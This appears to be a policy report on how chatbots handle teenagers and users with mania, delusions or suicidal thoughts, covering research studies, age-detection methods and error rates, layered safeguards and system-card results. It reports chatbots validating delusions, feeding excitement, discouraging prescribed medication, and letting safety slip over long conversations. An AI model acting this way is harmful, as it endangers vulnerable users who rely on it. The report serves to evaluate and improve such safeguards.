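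Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports of harm, and clinicians judged that mania was present in 16 and loss of sleep in 29. Eleven of the 16 came from relatives or others who knew the user, although these people wrote fewer than half of all the reports. One possible reason is that people who are manic often don't think they are ill. The researchers give no figure for mania among the 13 users under 18.

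*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is a case report on a man in his thirties who came to a British emergency department after sleeping about five hours in six nights. He had taken several drugs, including psilocybin and cocaine, and believed that his brain had been "rewired and perfected". He gave the doctors a transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o.

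The chatbot gave him some sound advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", offered tips on publicizing his revelations and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. When he asked what mania was, it treated the question as evidence that he was well, answering that manic people usually lack insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode, and they can't tell how much the chatbot contributed.

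The only scores for mania alone come from tests of models. *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, 2024) tested 14 models, now long out of date, on 16 short sets of messages, three of them about mania. In one, a user who is angry, hasn't slept for two days and has plenty of energy asks whether skydiving or climbing without ropes would be more fun. Of the ten general-purpose models, only Claude 3 Opus did well on mania. Warning three Llama 2 models that users might be in a mental health emergency made their replies to psychosis safer, but not their replies to mania.

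Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, ran a much larger test. A language model played users who each had one of five conditions, including mania, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to approve a risky plan or glorify an extreme state. It held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

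Replies were most concerning when the simulated user was manic or psychotic, and they also worsened faster over those conversations. Of the five conditions, obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the least concerning replies. Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims received less concerning replies than users with a condition. Across all conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1 and GPT-5 about 3. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok, which did especially badly with manic users.

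The simulated user's messages were meant to provoke bad replies, so these scores do not measure how often real users receive them. The rating model's scores correlated only moderately with those of individual clinicians (0.49), although the clinicians' scores correlated even less with one another (0.41). None of the 30 user profiles was specifically a teenager.

None of these studies shows whether an enthusiastic reply makes a manic episode longer or worse. OpenAI's figures don't help, because the company reports psychosis and mania together.

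### Diagnosis and ordinary help

A critic could object that a chatbot should not look for signs of mania. It cannot examine anyone, and OpenAI forbids it to give diagnoses. An adult is entitled to fly to Iceland tomorrow, even if it is a bad idea. A teenager who gets a lecture on mental health whenever she is excited may come to think that excitement is a symptom of illness.

False alarms make this objection stronger. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 teenagers who mention a sleepless night and a big plan are manic, and that a chatbot spots nine of them but also wrongly suspects mania in 5% of the rest. It would then suspect about 500 healthy teenagers. These numbers are invented, but mania is rare enough that most of the teenagers who get the cautious reply will probably be well, so it has to be a reply that a healthy teenager would not mind. Chatbots have not always managed this. Psychiatrists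 thought that most of the replies Grabb and colleagues counted as safe were too guarded.

But a chatbot can suggest a delay without diagnosing anyone. A friend who hears about the Iceland plan might say, "You haven't slept for two days. Can we look at flights tomorrow?" A healthy traveller would lose very little by waiting. Telling someone that he is *not* manic is also a diagnosis, and GPT-4o came close to that with Shah and Morrin's patient. A chatbot that follows the ban on diagnosis should be as reluctant to tell a user that he is well as to tell him that he is ill.

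Asking has limits, because a manic user may reply that he has never felt better. Sleep is probably the best subject to ask about first. The British patient had little insight into his condition but recognized that he had insomnia. There is also some evidence that one calmer reply can help. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five turns. The effect was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and the researchers measured it across all five conditions together.

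The objection is strongest against withholding information, since the user can easily find a flight himself. The chatbot should still never add to the excitement, and it should ask about sleep before helping with a sudden, costly plan. If an adult gives an ordinary explanation, the chatbot should help. It has reason to wait longer before helping when it could make the purchase itself, when the step is hard to undo or when the user is a minor.

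With a teenager, the chatbot should also ask whether anyone at home has noticed a change. Hypomania is by definition visible to other people, and a parent who has seen the teenager's light on late every night this week has better evidence than a chatbot with one evening's messages.

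## How a service decides that a user is a minor

OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers apply only to accounts that ChatGPT treats as belonging to someone under 18. If ChatGPT treats a 15-year-old as an adult, the root-level bans still protect her, but the teen rules do not, and her parents will not get an alert.

### Four ways to establish age

The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. This costs almost nothing and identifies every child who answers honestly, but a child who wants an adult account can enter an earlier birth year.

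Parents can also link their account to their child's. Because a parent knows the child's age, this is the best evidence a service can get without seeing a document. But the parent has to know about the account, and only about half of the parents in the Pew survey thought their teenager used chatbots.

In age prediction, a program uses account data and behavior to estimate whether a user is under 18. It can cover every account without asking users to do anything, but the result is a guess.

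The remaining method is to check a document or a face. A passport or driving licence shows an exact date of birth, and the service can compare its photo with a live selfie. Facial age estimation needs only the selfie. A model trained on many faces of known age estimates how old the person looks, without having to identify them.

Companies usually ask everyone for a date of birth, predict each user's age in the background, and request a selfie or document only from people who dispute the prediction.

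### What three companies do

By mid-December 2025 OpenAI had begun to introduce age prediction on consumer ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and the company's current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, name these signals:

- the age the user gave
- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the user is active
- patterns of use over time
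- the general topics of the conversations

The company has not published how much each signal counts. It says it defaults to the under-18 experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Taken literally, this would put every new account in teen mode, because a new account has no history. But a stated adult age seems to count heavily, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts that were registered as adults never switched to teen mode.

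Age predictions can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for a year may find the account in teen mode. The account stays active, and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify. The user can prove her age in the account settings through Persona, an identity-verification company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting her age. Verification is not open to every account, but OpenAI says that adults can use it at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into teen mode.

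The opposite mistake is harder for a parent to correct. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, his mother cannot verify his age for him, even if her account is linked to his. OpenAI advises parents to talk to the teenager about doing it himself, but a boy who is pleased to have lost his restrictions has little reason to agree.

Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude, and users must confirm that they are 18 or over when they set up an account. In December 2025 the company announced that it would flag suspected minors and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that a user who loses an account this way gets an email with a link to Yoti, an age-verification company. The user can take a selfie for an age estimate, photograph an ID or share proof of age from Yoti's own app. Anthropic restores the account if the user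 passes. The company does not list the signs that lead it to suspect that a user is a minor.

Anthropic also gets age information from app stores. New laws in some American states require the stores to verify users' ages and pass the result to developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* describes how the Claude mobile app uses this information to block people the store has identified as under 18. A teenager who opens Claude in a web browser would presumably not go through this check.

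Character.AI identifies minors with an in-house tool that analyses users' chats and connected accounts, as Futurism reported. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* adds that Persona carries out verification. The company chose to keep minors on its platform, but said in a statement to Fortune (2025) that it would end their open-ended chats with characters, the feature at the center of the lawsuits, by 25 November 2025. Until then it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, with the limit falling over the following weeks. It promised teenagers other activities with the characters, such as making videos and stories.

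An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some content and features on ChatGPT, but loses all access to Claude until Yoti confirms that she is an adult. A minor whom Anthropic fails to detect uses a product without a teen mode, although under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should adjust its behavior if the user seems to be a child.

In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI argues against excluding teenagers, comparing it to telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet until they turned 18. The company reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That is a good argument for letting teenagers use a homework tool, but it is less relevant to Character.AI, whose main attraction was conversation with fictional characters.

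### A million accounts

An age predictor gives each account a score, and the company chooses a threshold above which it treats the account as a minor's. Suppose that minors own 10% of a service's 1,000,000 accounts, and that the predictor finds 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

Of the 100,000 minors, 90,000 go into teen mode and 10,000 stay on adult accounts. Of the 900,000 adults, 45,000 go into teen mode by mistake. Teen mode then contains 135,000 accounts, a third of which belong to adults. The predictor classifies 95% of adults correctly, but adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate puts many adults in teen mode.

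If the company lowers the threshold, it catches more minors but also flags more adults. The rates below are invented too, but they follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Minors found | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults' share of teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

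Lowering the threshold from high to middle protects 15,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or 2.4 adults for each minor. Lowering it again, from middle to low, protects only 7,000 more minors and restricts another 90,000 adults, or about 13 for each minor. The last few minors are hard to find without restricting many adults because they use the service much as adults do.

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Requiring selfies from thirteen adults may be justified if it protects one child, but disabling their accounts in the middle of a job is harder to justify, so a company that disables accounts needs stronger evidence than one that only restricts them. The threshold also depends on the share of accounts that belong to minors. If that share were only 2%, as it might be on a service for professionals, the middle threshold would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000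 adults, so nearly three quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer a high threshold for classifying a user as a minor, although the lawsuits give it a reason to prefer a low one. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a comparison of the adult and teen versions, states that teenagers see no ads, while adults on the cheaper plans may. The company can therefore lose advertising income when it places an adult in teen mode.

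Appeals only help adults who were mistaken for minors. If 30,000 of the 45,000 restricted adults verified their age, adults' share of teen mode would fall from 33% to 14%. The 10,000 missed minors would still be treated as adults, because the service doesn't ask them for a selfie.

### Published error rates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI have not published error rates for the systems they use to flag minors. The only figure comes from a leak. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied evenly, ChatGPT would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI may have improved the system since. The report does not include the number of adults wrongly flagged as minors. This makes the 12% hard to judge,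 since any predictor can find more minors by flagging more adults.

An average also doesn't show which minors the system misses. The signals OpenAI names probably identify a minor who asks about algebra at five in the afternoon more reliably than one who writes about loneliness at three in the morning. The second minor may look more like an adult, but needs the protections more. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happens.

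The evidence on face checks is much better. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age-estimation algorithms on about eleven million photos for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and they have since added newer algorithms. In results up to August 2025, Yoti's latest algorithm misjudged the age of 18- to 24-year-olds by an average of 3.3 years in photos from immigration offices and 4.3 years in webcam photos from border crossings.

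With errors of this size, a service that accepted everyone who looked 18 would let in many 17-year-olds. One remedy is Challenge 25, a policy that requires anyone who looks younger than 25 to provide further proof of being 18. Hanaoka and colleagues measured how often algorithms judged people of each age to be 25 or older, which would let them through without further proof.

| Actual age | Yoti | Regula |
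|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 17 | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| 18 | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 24.2% | 12.0% |

The share of minors who would pass rises steeply towards 18. Yoti's algorithm was nearly seven times as likely to pass a 17-year-old as a 14-year-old. As the two bottom rows show, it would also require about 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds to prove their age in another way. The algorithm from Regula, a competitor, passed fewer minors but also fewer young adults. The weakest algorithm in the test estimated that more than half of 17-year-olds were 25 or older.

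Error rates also differ by sex and birthplace. Yoti's algorithm misjudged 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia and 11% of those born in East Africa as 25 or older, compared with 5% of those born in Eastern Europe. The rates for boys from the same three regions were 2.0%, 1.2% and 0.6%. The figures for some groups are based on very few errors, so their exact ratios mean little, but most of the algorithms overestimated girls' ages more often than boys'. A face check could therefore give girls less protection than boys of the same age.

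Yoti (2025) notes that NIST ranked an earlier version of its algorithm first for accuracy on visa photos of 13- to 16-year-olds, so Yoti is not an unusually poor performer. The technology is also improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest Challenge 25 error rate in the NIST tests was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, and that differences between groups were shrinking.

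These numbers apply only loosely to chatbots. Anthropic and OpenAI do not say how old a person must look to pass, and the August 2025 results include no algorithm under Persona's name. NIST also tested stored photos and did not examine attempts to fool a camera. Most importantly, a face check happens only after another method has flagged the account, so its accuracy does not measure how many minors are never flagged.

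### Privacy and free expression

Age prediction requires a company to study every user's habits to find the minority who are young. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a user who accepts that OpenAI stores these conversations may not expect it to use their topics to infer her age. The fact that the company already holds the data and scans messages for other risks lessens this concern but doesn't remove it, because drawing a new conclusion about someone from old data can still intrude on her privacy. OpenAI lets users object by email. A user whose account is eligible can also end the predictions by verifying her age, but this requires a scan of her face or passport.

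TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that when OpenAI extended age prediction worldwide, some adults were put in teen mode and complained that the process for getting out invaded their privacy. Their worry has some basis, because in October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used to review age appeals.

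Companies can lower this risk by keeping less data. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and Yoti deletes it as soon as it has checked the user's age. OpenAI never receives the image, but it does receive a date of birth or an age estimate. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. OpenAI has some reason to want more for teenagers, since it needs to know when they will turn 18, but a pass would be enough for a 40-year-old. Hanaoka and colleagues note that age estimation can work without storing a photo.

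The free-expression objection is that age checks can restrict what adults read and write. In teen mode, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, violent or romantic roleplay and depictions of self-harm. An adult novelist whom the system mistakes for a 16-year-old may be unable to get help with a chapter about a suicide. OpenAI can answer that she keeps her account and can regain full access in a few minutes by proving her age. That is a good answer for most people, but it is weaker for someone who has no ID and looks young, and for someone who wants to write about abuse or sexuality without revealing her identity to a company.

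Teenagers have an interest in free expression too. A 17-year-old may want to write honestly about a friend's death, and a system that treats him like a 13-year-old will sometimes make that harder. OpenAI's commitment to avoid condescending to teenagers addresses this in principle, but the teen mode protections it describes are the same for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

Altman has written that asking adults for ID compromises their privacy but is a worthwhile trade-off. For ChatGPT this seems right as long as the restrictions stay mild, the appeal works and the company deletes the images. The trade-off would be easier to accept if OpenAI published its error rates, because users could then see how many adults are wrongly treated as minors and how many minors benefit.

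### The same protection for everyone

A company could avoid most of these problems by applying the teenage rules to every user. In the example, the 10,000 missed minors would have the same protection as the other minors, and nobody would need to show a passport.

This would also help adults, who were most of the people in the reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Teen mode ends at about the age when psychotic disorders often begin. OpenAI lets adults choose some extra safety settings, but a person who is losing touch with reality is unlikely to look for them.

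Under the common rules, 900,000 adults would lose things they may reasonably want, such as a love story told in the first person or a violent scene for a screenplay. They would object, and the company might respond by weakening the rules until adults accepted them, which could leave teenagers with less protection than they have now. Some of the teenage measures also make no sense for adults. A 35-year-old has no parent to alert. If she asks for a polite way to avoid explaining a scar to her colleagues, she has a claim to privacy that a 14-year-old hiding a fresh injury from her mother does not.

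A company could instead start everyone in the stricter mode and let adults leave it. If leaving takes only a click, the protection again depends on users being honest about their age. The company could require an ID, but then every adult who wants the full product would have to show one.

The argument is much easier for the three bans themselves, because OpenAI already applies them at every age:

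- **Delusions:** This ban could apply to adults entirely unchanged. No adult benefits from hearing that newscasters really are reading her mind, and a story that both sides treat as fiction does not affirm a belief.
- **Self-harm:** The ban on encouraging or enabling it could apply unchanged as well, since a method is as dangerous to a man of 40 as to a boy of 15. Age matters for related subjects, such as fiction that depicts a suicide.
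- **Mania:** A chatbot should not feed anyone's excitement, whatever their age, but it has reason to hold back practical help for longer with a minor.

Age detection therefore matters least for the most dangerous replies, provided the model obeys the bans. It matters more for keeping secrets, alerting parents, limiting roleplay and deciding how firmly to involve another adult. A company that relied on teen mode to stop its chatbot from helping with self-harm would leave all its adult users and every undetected minor unprotected.

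## How the rules are put into effect

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has used ChatGPT for algebra since autumn and has lately told it that she feels like a burden to her family. At one in the morning she writes that her cousin has agreed to take her dog and that nobody will have to worry about her after Friday. She does not mention suicide, but OpenAI's self-harm rule covers veiled messages like this one, so the chatbot should express concern and direct her to help. Several safeguards make that response more likely, though each can fail.

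### What happens to the message

The main safeguard is the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. The model should connect the dog and the deadline with what the girl wrote last week. If it doesn't, it may tell her that the dog will love her cousin's garden. A filter for harmful replies would let that reply through because it is harmless in itself.

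In teen mode, the system prompt and other settings lead the model to apply the stricter rules for minors. These instructions can lose influence as a conversation grows, and they cannot ensure that the model interprets a message correctly. If a girl writes that she is giving away her pet, the model may have been told that she is 15 and still fail to detect that this can be a way of saying goodbye before suicide.

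Safety classifiers score the conversation separately. In August 2025 OpenAI said it automatically blocked replies that its classifiers identified as violating the model's training, with stronger protections for minors. It admitted some had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The girl's message is hard to score because people give up dogs for many reasons.

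If the software detects acute distress, it can hand the conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sent such conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By October 2025 OpenAI was sending many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give users a good reply faster. The router doesn't help if the software misses a user's distress, and even when the software detects it, the new model takes over a conversation that may already contain bad replies from the old one.

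The reply should include a crisis referral. ChatGPT directs Americans to the 988 crisis line, British users to Samaritans and people elsewhere to an online directory. In December 2025, OpenAI said it had added more local helplines. OpenAI wants the model to urge teenagers in imminent danger to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The model normally writes the referral as part of its answer, so it can leave the referral out, and a teenager who receives one can ignore it.

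A person may then review the case. At OpenAI, trained reviewers check possible signs of serious self-harm before the company alerts a parent. Reviewers understand context better than a classifier, but they are slower, and a child who writes at night could be left alone until morning. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so reviewers see only the cases that the software selects.

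A parental alert can reach a parent only if the parent's and minor's accounts are linked, which requires the minor's permission. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a minor was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. But emergency services need a location, and a chatbot company may know only roughly where a user lives.

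OpenAI calls this combination of safeguards "defense in depth". It works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous messages independently, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But a message that the model treats as small talk may get past the classifier too. If all three missed the same messages, one in ten would still get through. The router, the reviewers and the alert all depend on software detecting the danger, so an indirect message can defeat most of the system at once.

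### From the written rule to training

In October 2025, OpenAI described how it had trained ChatGPT to better handle conversations involving self-harm, delusions or mania. The company writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that list the signs of each kind of sensitive conversation and describe good and bad replies. It measures how its models perform, asks outside experts to review its definitions, retrains the models and measures again.

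Over a few months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies to messages about mental health, rated the replies of different models, or analysed those replies in more detail. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries.

A developer can train the model on a clinician's ideal reply to a message, making each word of that reply more probable after the message. Clinicians' ratings can also train a reward model, in the same way as ordinary users' preferences. This should reduce sycophancy, because a psychiatrist is less likely than a distressed user to prefer a reply that agrees with the user.

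OpenAI also uses safe completion, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety limits. A student who asks about suicide for a psychology essay might get a general answer without dangerous details, whereas an older model might have refused or answered in full.

Training also has to cover users who seem happy. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play, ask curious questions and subtly reinforce the idea. The company was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. It added mania to the written rule two months later, after this work had begun.

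The written rule and the training can also differ. In one reply OpenAI published to illustrate the new training, ChatGPT directly contradicts a frightened user's delusion: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." In the Model Spec of the same date, neither approved reply about the newscasters denies that they can read minds. The user who fears the aircraft is much more distressed, which may justify the difference, but the Spec does not explain when the model should contradict a belief so plainly.

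The company reported these results for the October 2025 update:

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in live use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Score on automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
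| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated tests show much more progress than the clinicians' ratings. On psychosis and mania, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8% in the automated tests, a drop of almost 90%, while clinicians saw a drop of 39%. The two comparisons used different conversations and different older models. But OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so the clinicians' comparison, which was with GPT-4o, should if anything have shown the larger improvement. One possible explanation is that the company trained the model on the same taxonomies that the automated tests use, so the model may have improved more at meeting those criteria than at giving replies a psychiatrist would consider good.

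A fall of 65% also does not show how many bad replies remain. If 10% of replies in these conversations were bad before the fall, 3.5% would be bad after it, compared with 0.35% if the starting rate was 1%. The test scores don't show the remaining rate either, because OpenAI builds the tests from cases that its models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

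### Results from system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, and it includes the results of safety tests. For its mental health tests, OpenAI typically uses very long conversations and inserts bad replies from older models. The new model has to respond well even though it appears to have just said something harmful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, published on 6 August 2026, was the company's first card with separate tests for users under 18. It covers two models, Sol and the smaller Luna. The figures below show the share of replies that did not violate OpenAI's policies.

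| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, all ages | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Self-harm, under 18 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Eating disorders, under 18 | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance, under 18 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm, simulated long conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Mental health, simulated long conversations | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |

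Sol has three self-harm scores, ranging from 90.1% to 98.7%, because each test uses different conversations. The highest comes from the test for teenagers, but this does not show that Sol is safer with teenagers than with adults.

Of these tests, the simulated conversations come closest to a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot for hours. An AI model plays a user who reacts to each reply and tries to draw out replies that break the rules, and OpenAI checks every reply instead of only the last. Sol did significantly worse here than the model it replaced. Its failures on self-harm rose from 3.3% of replies to 9.9%. At that rate, a conversation with 20 replies would include about two failures.

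OpenAI released the model anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model on live users, and promised to keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. Both results may be correct, because real users are mostly less provocative than the simulated one. But live measurements can easily miss a change in conversations that are rare and hard to detect. The company launched ChatGPT for Teens twelve days after the release.

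Eating disorders had the lowest score of the under-18 tests, even after rising from 63.5% to 80.8%. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between the new and old models on these tests. A rise that large would normally be significant unless the test contained only a few dozen cases, so the scores for teenagers may be quite imprecise. The other three under-18 categories are sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, so none of the six covers delusions or mania. The mental health test covers emergencies involving them, but it is not specific to teenagers.

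In September, OpenAI built the rules for minors into the main training of its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including self-harm, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, also improved in all six. GPT-6 Luna improved in five and did slightly worse on self-harm, though the decline was not statistically significant. In the simulated long conversations, GPT-6 Sol and Luna performed about as well as their predecessors, so there is no sign that OpenAI had repaired the drop in August.

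OpenAI runs its general self-harm tests without the classifiers and other outer safeguards, so ChatGPT users may be safer than these scores suggest. But it ran Astra's under-18 tests with its protections for minors in place.

Anthropic has also found that longer conversations are harder for its models to handle. It reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of its longer test conversations. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gave only the change in a combined safety score from the previous model, with no separate result for self-harm. Both companies have since released newer models.

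### Long conversations and memory

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. In its example, a chatbot correctly mentions a suicide hotline when a user first expresses intent, but gives an answer that violates the rules after many messages. OpenAI explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. The conversation may look less and less like those the company trained the model on, although the model does not change during a chat.

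By October 2025, OpenAI had a new test of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The accompanying graph showed conversations in which the user asks for self-harm instructions, and a model can pass such a test by refusing every time. The girl with the dog asks for nothing, so the model has to detect that several ordinary remarks add up to a warning.

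OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update that spring improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually. If the share of safe replies rose by half, it was at most two thirds before the update, since a higher share would have passed 100%. ChatGPT was therefore probably failing at least a third of the time on this harder test.

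The same update addressed warning signs spread over several conversations. If the girl wrote about being a burden last Tuesday and opens a new chat tonight, a model without access to Tuesday's chat has only the dog and the deadline as evidence. OpenAI therefore has a separate model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. With them, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

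In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Mistakes matter because a summary can influence conversations that the user thinks are unrelated. If a summary recorded a girl's short story about suicide as her own plan, the chatbot might express concern for her when she asked about chemistry, and she might not know why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, so such effects may be uncommon.

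The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. Delusions and mania seem to be good candidates too, because they develop over days or weeks. A note that a boy has stopped sleeping, for example, could be very useful in a chat a few days later. But ordinary memory can also help a delusion persist from one chat to the next. Parents with linked accounts can switch memory off, which would make it harder for ChatGPT to continue a shared fantasy, but also harder for it to notice that a teenager has changed.

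### Flagged messages in the Raine case

Better detection helps only if the company or its chatbot acts on what is detected. The original complaint by Adam Raine's parents, filed in August 2025, alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. According to his parents, the system never stopped a conversation.

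OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that he got around the chatbot's warnings and broke the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm.

If the figures are accurate, detection was not the main problem. A company could reasonably decline to act on every message scoring just above 50%, since many would be false alarms. It is harder to defend inaction after 23 messages above 90% from the same account, or after the weekly number of flagged messages had risen about tenfold. OpenAI's argument that Adam got around the warnings does not fully answer this point. A classifier may still flag a user's questions after he has gotten the model to treat them as harmless, which is why a separate system is valuable.

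The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This figure is weaker evidence, because repeatedly urging someone to call a suicide hotline would also raise the count.

OpenAI seems to have had no procedure at the time for contacting outside help in response to such flags. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it had a team of human reviewers for cases where users planned to harm others, and that it might report imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI added parental controls, with alerts about self-harm, in September 2025.

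### What teen mode added

ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, builds on these controls. According to *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (Ticong, 2026), it applies to free and paid personal plans, and parents can manage settings but cannot read private chats.

Much of what is new concerns homework. Study Mode guides teenagers through a problem with hints and questions, and parents can schedule Study Hours during which it is on by default. A reminder may suggest Study Mode when a student seems to be looking for a shortcut. Other features bear more directly on the bans:

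- a filter for sensitive content, which teenagers cannot switch off
- reminders to take a break and that ChatGPT is an AI
- Quiet Hours, set by a parent, when ChatGPT is unavailable
- parental alerts about eating disorders, in addition to those about self-harm

Quiet Hours, which already existed, may be the most useful of these features against mania. A chatbot that is unavailable from eleven at night cannot talk with an elated teenager until dawn, but it also cannot answer the girl with the dog, who wrote at one in the morning. A sensible design would still show her a helpline when she opened the app.

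News coverage made ChatGPT for Teens sound stricter than OpenAI's description did. The headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, suggests that the chatbot avoids the subject of suicide altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises safeguards for conversations about self-harm and does not say that the chatbot will generally refuse to have them. A parent who read only the headline might conclude that a suicidal teenager would get no reply, or that there was nothing left to worry about.

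Child safety experts were sceptical of ChatGPT for Teens from the start, arguing that OpenAI must first prove that it deserves trust (Bonifacic, 2026). The features are mostly reasonable, but parents cannot tell from a list of settings how often the model will break the rules.

### Whether to alert parents

The best argument for parental alerts is that a parent can do things a chatbot cannot, such as sit with the child that night, put dangerous things out of reach and take the child to a doctor. The parent may have no other warning, because most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody else. An alert also doesn't depend on the child, whereas a helpline number requires the child to act when they are least likely to.

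Alerting parents makes a chatbot less confidential. Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because it is not a parent, and fear of parents finding out already keeps some suicidal young people from seeking help. A teenager who learns that ChatGPT may alert her parents could stop mentioning how she feels, open an account with a false age or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. No one has measured how many teenagers do this. If many do, alerts could leave the teenagers in most danger with less protection than before.

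An alert could also put a teenager in danger at home. A boy may be suicidal because his father beats him, or because he is gay and his parents would throw him out. Even a notice with no details will make a parent ask what is wrong. The Under-18 Principles let the model suggest a teacher or doctor instead of a parent, but an automatic alert goes to whoever linked the account.

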